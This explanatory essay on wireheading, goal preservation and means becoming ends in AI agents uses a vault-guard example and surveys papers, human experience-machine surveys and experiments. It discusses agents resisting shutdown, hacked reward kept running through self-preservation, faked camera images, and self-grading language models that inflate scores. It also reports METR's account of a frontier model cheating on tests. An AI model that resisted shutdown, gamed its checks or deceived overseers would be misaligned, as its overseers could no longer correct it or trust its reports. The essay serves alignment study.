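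Omohundro also expects these systems to want accurate beliefs. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he lists better sensors and the detection of deception among the things they will seek. In the vault example, suppose a thief will use the front door with probability 0.6 and the back door with probability 0.4, and the guard can stop him only by standing at the right one. Without a sensor, the guard stands at the front and saves the diamond 60% of the time. A sensor that predicts the door correctly 90% of the time raises this to 90%, while one that always predicts the front door leaves it at 60%.

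The sensor's accuracy helps the guard only if it could change the guard's choice. If the sensor were right 55% of the time, the front door would still be the better choice even when the sensor predicted the back, so the guard would have no use for the sensor.

A reward-seeker has the same reasons to want accurate beliefs and to protect its goal. If it plans to break into the register, for example, it needs to know how the register works and when the owner sleeps. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro advises designers to define a chess robot's utility by what they want to happen in the world, not by a register that counts its wins. But if they have already given the robot the wrong goal, its drive to protect that goal will preserve the mistake.

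Omohundro's argument about consistency has the same limit. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will waste its energy travelling in circles, so it has reason to make its preferences consistent. But consistent preferences about camera pictures would prevent that waste just as well as consistent preferences about diamonds.

The drive to protect goals also has exceptions. In the talk, Omohundro describes three:

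- A utility function might refer to its own stored copy, so that changing the copy raises utility.
- It might take up so much memory that the agent deletes parts it expects never to use.
- An agent might give itself a desire for costly revenge and reveal this to its enemies to deter them.

His 2013 post adds the case of agents under threat. A defeated military system, for example, would rather accept a modification that keeps some of its original goals than be destroyed.

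Suppose again that the owner puts a new diamond in the vault every evening, so guarding for ever is worth 8 to the guard and an unguarded vault is worth 5. She threatens to scrap the guard unless it agrees to care about her paintings as well, which would divide its attention and reduce the diamond's nightly chance of staying safe to 0.65, for a total of 6.5. If the guard refuses, and the probability that she carries out the threat is p, its expected value is 8 − 3p. If p is above 0.5, the guard should accept, because caring about the paintings too would then serve its original goal better than refusing.

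### Keeping a hacked reward running

A guard that has set its register to 1 still runs on a computer in the world. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 every night until the computer fails for good. If it does nothing, the chance of failure is 5% a night. If it maintains its hardware and protects its power supply, the chance is 1%. Where q is the chance of surviving each night and γ discounts later nights as before, its expected total is

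1 / (1 − γq).

| Weight on each later night (γ) | Does nothing | Maintains its hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 50.3 |

A guard has no reason to look after itself if it cares only about tonight, but it has a strong reason if it plans far ahead. A guard that plans far ahead may then behave like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which acted as if survival were its only goal.

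Even the desire to survive gives an agent only a limited interest in the truth. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever it takes a particular action. Once a survival-seeking agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it will never take that action again, so it will not find out if the danger later disappears.

Agents that can deceive themselves only by replacing their observations face a harder choice, because they cannot watch for threats while doing so. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then deceive itself. A prediction-seeking agent faces a similar dilemma, because it needs information about its surroundings to survive, but gathering that information leads to the prediction errors it wants to avoid.

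Herd and colleagues expect an agent that rationally hacks its own motivation to preserve its ability to survive. They add that the only certain way for it to avoid human interference is to eliminate humans, so even a wireheading superintelligence could threaten humanity. Such an agent could be dangerous, but it would not necessarily attack. An attack could also get it destroyed, so an agent comparing risks might prefer to hide or negotiate.

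Some agents would not take care of themselves. The essayist Tomasik (2014) points out that a simple reinforcement learner with no sense of boredom may exploit one source of reward until it dies of exhaustion or dehydration. A light-seeking robot might press itself against a bulb forever. These agents repeat what has brought reward before, without a model that could predict the danger.

Tomasik also reports asking the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead. Schmidhuber replied that the AIs that do not wirehead would be the ones to survive. This is a good reason to expect few agents like the robot at the bulb. But a wireheaded agent that maintains its hardware could survive too, so surviving agents need not value anything beyond their own reward.

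Such a guard might even keep protecting the diamond if the owner would cut its power after a theft, since that would end its reward. But if the guard acquired its own generator, it would no longer need the diamond or the owner's trust.

### What competence requires

An agent that can carry out long plans in the world must have learned a good deal about it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim. The agent in the proof receives a goal as an instruction and chooses actions. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The agent has a maximum failure rate δ for goals up to depth n, meaning that it achieves each of them at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

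Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues give a method for calculating an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, and prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how likely a diamond is to survive a guarded night. We tell the guard either to press the left button and then have the diamond survive at most k of the next 100 guarded nights, or to press the right button and then have it survive more than k. An ideal guard presses the button for the more likely outcome. If the true probability is 0.8, it will press the right button for every k up to 79 and the left button from 80 onwards. We can infer the 0.8 from the k at which it switches, even if we can't read its internal workings.

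With a true probability of 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.1, the formula limits the error to about 0.06 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.006 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with unchanging rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other. A vault whose diamond might vanish for good would break the last condition, so the example needs the owner to replace it. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen, but the recovered models were still accurate on average when the agents did well on average.

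They also prove that agents aiming only at the next state are an exception. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, nobody can infer anything about the probabilities from its choices.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The goals still refer to real states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals refer only to observations, the agent need not know the underlying world to perform perfectly. For example, a guard could be excellent at producing camera pictures without having an accurate model of the vault.

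None of this shows what an agent values. Richens and colleagues assume that the goal is known, and they recover the model from that goal and the agent's choices. The agent must also be good at opposite goals, such as making the diamond survive more than 79 nights and making it survive at most 79, so an agent that fits the theorem would lose the diamond if asked to. Richens and colleagues add that their proof shows only that the agent's choices contain a model, not how the agent uses it.

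A good model gives an environmental goal something to refer to, because an agent cannot aim to keep a diamond safe if nothing in its model represents the diamond. But a good model also helps an agent that wants reward, for instance by predicting whether a photograph will fool the camera.

### When a means becomes an end

Motivation drift, by contrast, can give an agent goals it did not start with. As value spreads from reward to whatever predicts it, the agent can come to value something for its own sake that it once valued only as a means.

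One reason a learning agent might come to value things other than its original goal is that doing so saves computation. An agent that values only its original goal has to follow every plan through to the end. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible paths. If the agent has learned how good each position is after two steps, it only has to compare nine positions. Herd and colleagues note that the neuroscientist Read Montague called the human ability to attach value to new things and ideas our "superpower".

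Learning that an action leads to reward does not make the action an end in itself. Suppose a guard has learned that locking the door leads to reward, and gives locking a value of 0.9. The owner then sells the diamond behind the door and stops sending reward. If the guard's learning halves the gap between the learned value and the actual reward each night, the value of locking will fall to 0.45, then 0.225, and below 0.01 after seven nights. The guard valued locking only because it predicted reward. Locking would have become an end if the guard kept doing it for its own sake, knowing that it no longer led to anything.

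According to Herd and colleagues, the Christian who lost his faith but still wants to help the poor passes this test. In an AI system, the value might persist for the simpler reason that nothing can correct it. If the developers stop updating the system after training, the estimate for locking the door will stay at 0.9. If the agent comes to treat locking as a terminal goal and can plan changes to itself, it will also have Omohundro's reason to protect that goal.

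Instrumental reasoning can lead an agent from wanting reward to wanting things in the world, but it doesn't lead the agent to want the diamond in particular. Suppose the camera is right 90% of the time and the guard gets its reward whenever the camera shows a diamond. Reward then follows a real diamond 90% of the time and a camera image of a diamond every time. If value spreads to whatever best predicts reward, the guard will come to value the image more than the diamond.

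### An agent that never gets past the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that valuing a few means for their own sake can be disastrous, even though it might seem to help an agent reach its end. They study an AI that learns a human's goals by watching her choices. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for the sake of her health, the AI may conclude that she prefers the taste of vegetables, mistaking an instrumental goal for a terminal one.

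The main example has three states, which we can picture as stages in an agent's work recovering stolen diamonds. On most nights the agent waits for a lead, with a 1% chance of getting one, and the diamond's owner gets 0. Once it has a lead, it spends a night following the thief, and the owner loses 1. The next night it recovers the diamond, which is worth 100 to her, and goes back to waiting. A full round takes 102 nights on average, so she gets (100 − 1)/102, or about 0.97 a night. The worst the agent could do for her is follow the thief forever without catching him, which would lose her 1 every night.

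Now suppose the agent learns its goal from the owner's reactions. She is always pleased to hear that it is following a thief, so the agent gives each night it spends following one a value of 5, a twentieth of the value of a diamond.

| Whose values | Recovering diamonds, per night | Following the thief for ever, per night |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 0.97 | −1 |
| The agent's | 1.03 | 5 |

The agent will follow the thief for ever. In fact, any value above 0.99 for following him would be enough.

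Marklund and colleagues measure this kind of mistake with a number β between 0 and 1. Apart from changes of scale, the agent's reward function is

r̂ = (1 − β) · r + β · V,

where r is the human's true reward for each state and V is the long-run value of being there, including what she expects to follow. With the numbers above, the agent goes wrong once β exceeds about 0.02.

A common way of learning rewards can push β to 1. It asks people to choose between short sequences of events and assumes that they consider only the reward within each sequence, but people also consider where a sequence leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and consider where each one leads, the method will learn V instead of r, given enough suitable data. A night spent following the thief would then be worth about 97 and a night with the recovered diamond about 99, compared with 0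 for waiting.

They cite an experiment in which this seems to have happened. An agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there. The reward it had learned was high for climbing the ladder.

The same calculation applies to an agent's own goals. If an agent that values recovering diamonds comes to value following thieves in itself, and counts that value again every night, it will stop recovering diamonds. Its behaviour would be the same whether it had misread the owner's goals or its own goals had changed. But if its own goals had changed, it would be doing what it now wanted, so it would have no reason of its own to correct the problem.

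Value that spreads by association need not have this effect. An agent that likes following thieves only because it expects a diamond the next night has no reason to delay. The agent goes wrong if it treats the expectation as a reward it can collect repeatedly. Marklund and colleagues mention a classic method by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell for rewarding progress without changing which plans are best. Roughly, the agent gains reward when it moves closer to the goal and loses it again when it moves away, so it gains nothing by standing still.

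Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the environment that make the mistake dangerous: the agent can reach the rewarding state only rarely, and it can easily stay in a state that can lead to reward but provides very little itself. Recovering stolen diamonds fits this description, but keeping a diamond in a vault does not, because every night the diamond stays safe counts as a success. A guard there that also values a locked door would do little harm by spending every night beside one.

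Their theorem about slight mistakes covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of β to be too strict for most real cases. The theorem still shows that an agent can value a means only slightly and lose the end entirely.

### Which of these goals would a designer want?

Suppose the owner moves the diamond to a bank, tells the guard, and prepares to switch the guard off. The guard's response depends on what it values for its own sake.

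| What the guard values | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|
| The diamond's safety | Allow the move if it expects the bank to be safer |
| A clear picture of a diamond | Put a photograph in front of the camera |
| A locked vault | Stay on and guard an empty room |
| Accurate beliefs | Stay on and watch whatever it can learn most from |
| Its own survival | Resist being switched off |

The owner would want the guard that values the diamond's safety, provided that its concept of a diamond matches hers. Even that guard could cause trouble, since it would have a reason to stop her if it thought the bank was unsafe. She wants every guard to have accurate beliefs and working hardware, but only as means of protecting the diamond. A guard that valued either for its own sake would care about something in the world, but it would be no use to her once that goal conflicted with keeping the diamond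 safe.

She might still want the guard to value some means a little. Herd and colleagues describe a proposal by Richard Loosemore to spread an agent's motivation over very many concepts, so that a change in any one would have little effect. If the guard's concept of a diamond drifted to include photographs, also valuing locked doors might keep it at its post.

It is hard to decide how much value to give them. The diamond-recovery agent could safely value following a thief at up to 0.99, but if leads were ten times rarer, the limit would be about 0.1. The designer would have to know in advance how often the agent could succeed in order to choose a safe value. A value that was safe in training could also become unsafe if success later became rarer.

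## What do humans show about valuing the world from inside a mind?

People care about the world outside their minds. Parents, for example, want their children to be safe, not just to feel sure of it. But people know the world only through their senses and beliefs, and they can fool themselves. Humans are therefore a natural test case for whether an agent can keep a goal about its environment when a false belief would be more pleasant.

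### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick asked whether readers would plug in for life, and presumed that most would refuse. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, users forget that they plugged in. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

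Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well. It also resembles the plan in which the guard covers the lens and forgets doing so. Someone who wants to write a novel should plug in under the future-belief rule, because she will end up certain that she has written one, but she should refuse under the present-model rule, because she won't actually have written it.

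Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original question to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality over the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of those 66 gave reasons that Nozick had tried to rule out, such as a worry that the machine might break down. Among the remaining students, about three-quarters still preferred reality.

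People might also refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had always lived in a machine and could now leave. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87% would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% would stay if they were really a millionaire in Monaco.

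This suggests that many people care more about keeping their present life than about living in reality. But De Brigard asked only 24 students about each version, so the Monaco figure has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Rowland also points out that the machine is the status quo in these cases, so status quo bias now favours staying in it. Another critic, Basil Smith, objected that the students would lose their relationships if they left.

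Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. He described Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who must now choose the machine or reality for good. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and about 55% of respondents said he should choose it. Rowland then changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 people chose reality for him.

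Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, returned to the subject with larger samples of American adults recruited online. When he offered one group a machine with far more enjoyable experiences, 58% said they should refuse. He told another group that all their family and friends had already plugged into their own machines, and only 32% said they should refuse.

| Survey | The choice | People | Preferred reality |
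|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's machine or reality | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in the machine or wake up in prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Stay in the machine or wake up rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, who would be happier in the machine | 77 | 45% |
| Rowland (2017) | Boris, who would be equally happy in both | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | A much more enjoyable machine or reality | 140 | 58% |
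| Weijers (2018) | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 32% |

Attachment to the status quo explains part of the refusal, but probably not most of it. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher with the Boris story than with Nozick's question. Weijers attributes about 12 of these points to neutralising the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 16 to removing other distractions. An earlier pair of surveys, with 124 and 93 students, also found that the status quo made a difference of about 12 points. But Weijers measured this effect in people choosing for someone else, and it may be larger when they choose for themselves. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people may refuse because they dislike risk.

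Rowland's result shows that nearly everyone gives reality some weight, but not how much, because when happiness is equal, even a slight preference for reality decides the answer. The effect of family and friends is also hard to interpret. Someone who stays out of the machine to be with her real sister, even though the machine offers a more charming copy, values something in the world. If her sister leaves, she has less reason to stay out, but that doesn't mean she only cared about her own experiences.

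The people who would plug in need not be deceiving themselves either. They may want pleasure for its own sake and correctly predict that the machine will provide it. The refusals are more informative here, since they suggest that a person can foresee complete satisfaction and turn it down because it would be false. But they are answers to a hypothetical, and nobody had to give anything up.

### When hope is worth a few mistakes

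Outside the machine, people distort their beliefs in smaller ways. *Optimal Expectations* (Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, 2005) offers an explanation. Its model assumes that people enjoy looking forward to good things, so a hopeful belief makes life better before anything has happened. But people also act on their beliefs, and a belief that is too hopeful leads to bad decisions. In the model, each person holds the beliefs that make her well-being highest on average, counting both the anticipation and what really happens. She doesn't know that her beliefs are biased, and she makes the best decisions she can with them.

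A simplified example shows how the two effects balance. Suppose a thief will come to the vault tonight with probability 0.5, but the owner believes the probability is q. She can pay for a guard for a fraction x of the night, at a cost of x²/2, and the thief succeeds only if he comes while nobody is on guard. If the diamond is worth 1, she expects to end up with

1 − q(1 − x) − x²/2.

This is highest when x = q, so the safer she feels, the less guarding she buys. Suppose her total well-being is what she actually gets on average plus 0.2 times what she expects.

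| Chance of a thief, as she believes | What she expects | What she really gets | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| 0.375 | 0.695 | 0.617 | 0.756 |
| 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.594 | 0.750 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.700 |

Her well-being is highest when she believes the chance is 0.375. A little optimism reduces real value very little because an accurate belief leads her to guard at the best level, and small departures from that level do little harm. The first step away from the truth lowers real value by about 0.008, and the next step of the same size lowers it by about 0.023. If she were more optimistic than 0.375, the extra hope would be worth less than the extra losses.

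How much she deceives herself therefore depends on how much anticipation matters to her. If it counted for 0.5 instead of 0.2, her best belief would be that no thief will ever come, and she would leave the vault unguarded. In both cases she cares about the diamond, but she also cares about her beliefs. An agent following the present-model rule gives its beliefs no weight of their own, so it would not trade the diamond's safety for a more pleasant belief.

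Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole reviewed the evidence for such motivated beliefs in *Mindful Economics* (2016). They describe people avoiding information that might upset them, explaining away bad news, and acting in ways that reassure them about their own character. For example, like the guard that reads only the favourable reports, many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, choose not to be tested for whether they will develop it.

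Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested wishful thinking directly in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024). They asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which meant an electric shock might follow. People were worse at recognising these patterns, especially when they were ambiguous. Paying more for correct answers helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. This supports the idea that people tend towards comforting beliefs, but also shows that clear evidence limits that tendency.

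### Judging the future by present desires

Byrnes argues that human brains work roughly like observation-utility agents, which judge plans by their current values. He points out that plenty of people would choose not to wirehead. Surveys on the experience machine give some support to this, though people could also refuse out of fear or habit.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes attitudes that suggest people protect some desires more than others. Its author prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry but wouldn't mind if his taste changed. He would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. A realistic agent would protect both preferences, unless changing one served its present goals. A person's present goals can include a desire about which of her desires should last, and she judges changes by that too.

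This doesn't explain how someone could care about another person's opinion without wanting to manipulate it. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Byrnes addresses that problem by imagining Alex, who takes pride in his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who also values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. The trick would please Hugh later, but Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by it now, so he dislikes the plan.

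The imagined Hugh has the same job as the supervisor of an approval-directed agent. Byrnes adds that Alex might still go ahead if other desires outweighed his pride.

Byrnes traces this pride to what he calls Approval Reward, a proposed part of the brain's innate reward system. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he explains that it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It feels rewarding when the other person seems to feel good. He thinks the effect carries over to people who aren't there, so someone can take pride in doing what Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, even though they can't win a cartoon character's approval by deceiving it.

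One commenter doubts that imagined approval is a safe guide, since nothing will correct it if it drifts from what is good. The commenter also suggests that people behave well partly because their intelligence is limited, and that if designers limited an AI for the same reason, someone else would copy the design and remove the limit. Another commenter points out that tricking Hugh is risky because he would turn against Alex if he found out, so Alex's honesty may be a way of staying on good terms with him. The same commenter worries that AIs might seek approval from other AIs instead of from people.

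Byrnes replies that he is not proposing to copy people. If even a few people sometimes act on pride when they are sure nobody will find out, a brain can work that way, and he can try to learn how. This is a fair answer to the complaint that most people want approval from real people, but it doesn't answer the worry about drift. Byrnes also says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to a safe design.

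### Honesty without the risk of being caught

Byrnes returned to the subject four months later in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), where he argues with himself as an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A far more capable AI, the pessimist argues, could devise lies that nobody could ever discover, so it would not be deterred by imagining getting caught.

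The optimist replies that Byrnes fears being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is happy to disagree with people in public when he thinks he is right, even if they will think less of him. He therefore seems to care more about being honest and correct than about what others think. Byrnes concludes that such motives could survive a great difference in power, but only if they develop in the right way. His evidence is mostly his own introspection, and he has never held that kind of power.

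Byrnes describes two ways someone can come to take pride in a trait. On the "person-first" pathway, Bob might become a proud wine expert because the people he admires love wine. On the "desire-first" pathway, he might become one because he loved wine first and then came to admire others who did.

He trusts the person-first pathway less. An AI that learns from Hugh's approval may learn to seem honest, because Hugh expresses approval in every example, even though the AI may not have been honest in all of them. Seeming honest is also easier to learn, since Hugh reacts to what he sees. The bridge classifier had the same problem with its labels. So when an agent imagines Hugh, it may imagine someone who approves of a convincing appearance.

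Byrnes hopes the desire-first pathway could avoid this. An AI that disliked being confused and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly and honestly, and then take pride in doing so itself. He thinks his own honesty developed this way, but he is unsure of some details of the mechanism.

Either kind of pride also has to keep its meaning as the AI learns. If the designers keep adjusting the AI's reactions with new examples of honesty, it may eventually meet situations where the labels are wrong. If they stop, its understanding will keep changing, and the old lessons may no longer mean the same thing. Byrnes leans towards continuing to adjust the reactions, as happens with people, though he finds both options uncomfortable.

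### Where people differ from artificial agents

People show that a mind with access only to its own representations can still care about the world, even if it also has a taste for comforting beliefs. But people may stay honest with themselves partly because of their limitations, not only because of their values.

A person cannot just decide to be certain that a diamond is safe. To convince herself, she has to avoid the vault, question bad news or spend time with people who reassure her, and she will usually stop believing it if she gets a clear enough look at an empty shelf. An artificial agent with access to its own memory might be able to set the belief directly. If it valued hopeful beliefs even slightly, it might deceive itself much more than a person with the same values would. People have a comparable power only in the thought experiment of the experience machine.

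People also choose from relatively few plans for each decision. Byrnes estimates that people consider several plans a second, or millions a year, but they spread them over many decisions. An AI might instead compare a million ways to spend one evening and pick the one that its idea of an admired friend would like best, and the imagined friend could be approving of that plan only by mistake. Alex's version of Hugh may work well because it only has to judge the few tricks that Alex thinks of.

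## What do experiments with AI systems show?

Researchers have now built or observed real versions of several situations that were hypothetical in earlier sections. They have let language models set their own reward, searched neural networks for goals, compared planners' predictions with what happened, and investigated models that cheated on tests. Most of these studies record behaviour, and the same behaviour can come from a desire for reward, a mistaken world model or a habit. It therefore matters whether a study tests the reward, the evidence, the representation or the goal.

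### A model that marks its own work

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a lemma about an agent that can control how its own success is measured. The agent's reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on its observations. Africa and Ting assume that the agent can always take a tampering action with an expected reward of 1. Honest work can affect the observations only by changing the state of the world, and its expected reward is at most r, which is less than 1.

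An agent that tampers at every step gets a total of

1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1 / (1 − γ),

where γ discounts later rewards as before. No policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible reward. An agent that does one step of honest work and then acts optimally gets at most

r + γ / (1 − γ).

The difference between the totals is at least 1 − r, so the agent should always tamper. For example, if r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, tampering yields a total of 10, while starting with a step of honest work yields at most 9.8. The result holds however far ahead the agent plans. But the lemma is about agents that maximise the reward they receive, and it does not show that a trained network will be such an agent.

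Their experiment gives language models direct control over the measurement. A model answers a question and then gives its answer a grade between 0 and 1. Africa and Ting trained models in three conditions:

- In "Control", the reward is an external score for the answer, and the model does not grade itself.
- In "Honest", the model grades itself, but the reward is still the external score.
- In "Selfgrade", the model's own grade is the reward.

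Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the grade's control over the reward.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small models by current standards, had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run cycled through 100 examples over 500 rounds. When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

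Control over the reward explains only part of this gap. On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 in Selfgrade and by about 0.55 in Honest, where inflating the grade gained the model nothing. Africa and Ting call the 0.55 baseline overconfidence. Some of it may come from measuring accuracy with ROUGE, which scores how closely a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can get a low score. Film reviews allow a cleaner comparison because they have clear answers, and on these the gap was about 0.20 in Selfgrade and close to zero or negative in Honest.

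Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward. But correct answers earned no reward in that condition, so a simpler explanation is that Mistral kept the arithmetic ability it already had.

Training made high grades more common because they led to reward, but this does not show that either model values a high grade. Rewarding the models for writing "Tuesday" would have made that word more common in the same way. A model that valued high grades might look for new ways to get them, such as flattering a different grader, but the experiment did not test for this. The models also did not have to discover the shortcut, since grading themselves was part of the task.

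Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes a model's immediate incentive to inflate its grades. They warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation better, because it could still inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

### Looking for a goal inside the network

If behaviour leaves the goal uncertain, researchers can look for the goal inside the network and try to change it. *Searching for Goals* describes how Mini and colleagues did this in 2023 with a maze-solving network. They found that the network represented a feature that only imperfectly matched the goal rewarded in training, and that altering this representation changed the agent's behaviour. This is much better evidence than behaviour alone, because it identifies something inside the network that helps cause the mistake.

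*Searching for Goals* tries to repeat this in a richer setting. Its agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which a player has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The agent is a network with about 5 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it trained for a billion steps.

The study began with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but probes given only the agent's raw observations did just as well, because a player's surroundings and possessions usually make the next sensible goal obvious. The internal activity therefore seemed to contain no extra information about goals. Pushing that activity in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue anything new.

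Changing the weights worked much better. The study trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps, rewarding it for one thing, such as killing cows, while discouraging large changes to the weights. It then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original to kill cows as well as the retrained copy did. The method also worked for other aims, including making torches and building bridges across water.

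These weights may contain only the agent's reflexes, not its goals. An agent with a stronger tendency to attack any cow it sees will kill more cows, even without planning to. *Searching for Goals* favours an explanation of this kind and compares the tendencies to shards. It also found separate sets of weights for separate aims, and no general "goal slot" that could hold any target. The results show that small changes can redirect the agent, but not whether it represents a goal at all.

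Other networks seem to plan. *Searching for Goals* describes work by Taufeeque, Bush and their colleagues on an agent that was trained without an explicit world model but learned to plan by searching forwards from its position and backwards from the goal. Their environment had no other goal to give the agent, so nobody has yet shown that a planning process in these small agents can be redirected to a new goal.

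### Planners that exploit a learned world model

Some agents learn an explicit world model and use it to practise without acting in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber pointed out in 2018 that training inside an imperfect model can produce behaviour that earns a high reward there but does badly in reality. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it is an instance of the optimizer's curse.

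*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives an exact definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π really earns on average, and Ĵ(π) the total that the model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The guard that wrongly expected a photograph to scare off thieves had such a model, because it ranked the photograph above guarding.

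The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when an agent has a large enough range of policies. For example, if the policies can change freely over time, the model must rank at least one pair in the wrong order. The only exceptions are when the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or when all policies rank equally in the model or in reality. But the agent might never consider either policy in a wrongly ranked pair, and the difference between them might be tiny.

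The paper also shows that whenever a faulty model makes an agent rank two policies in the wrong order, some faulty reward function would make an agent with a perfect model do the same. So an observer who sees only that the guard prefers the photograph cannot tell whether it wants a picture, or wants the diamond but misunderstands thieves.

The paper therefore relaxes its definition of exploitation and derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding exploitation in the relaxed sense. Intuitively, mistakes build up over a plan. If a model has a 2% chance of going wrong at each step, a five-step plan has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and a fifty-step plan about 64%.

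*Dream-MPC* (2026) offers some practical support for short plans. Its agent plans ahead in a learned model, takes an action, and then plans again. On a task called Acrobot Swingup, the study found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards over ten test episodes for each of three training runs. It suggests that the short planning horizon and constant replanning may explain this, and that using several models instead of one could further reduce exploitation of model errors. The comparison covered only one task, and the study acknowledges that its models may be less accurate on others. Replanning also helps only if the next observation reveals the mistake, which is likely when a swinging arm is in the wrong place but not when a photograph hides the fact that a diamond is missing.

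*RENEW* (2026) uses preferences to repair a world model that a policy has exploited. It addresses only errors about what actions do, not errors in predicting reward. All this work concerns the agent's representation of the world, so even complete success would not change the agent's goal.

### Frontier models and their tests

The most capable models provide more worrying examples, though under less controlled conditions. The organisation METR tests AI models to estimate the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it reported detecting more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating.

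The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

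The model often chose a passing result over doing the task as intended, but it is less clear why. METR notes that prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Some cheating might therefore come from taking an instruction to pass the tests too literally. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later model cheated less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

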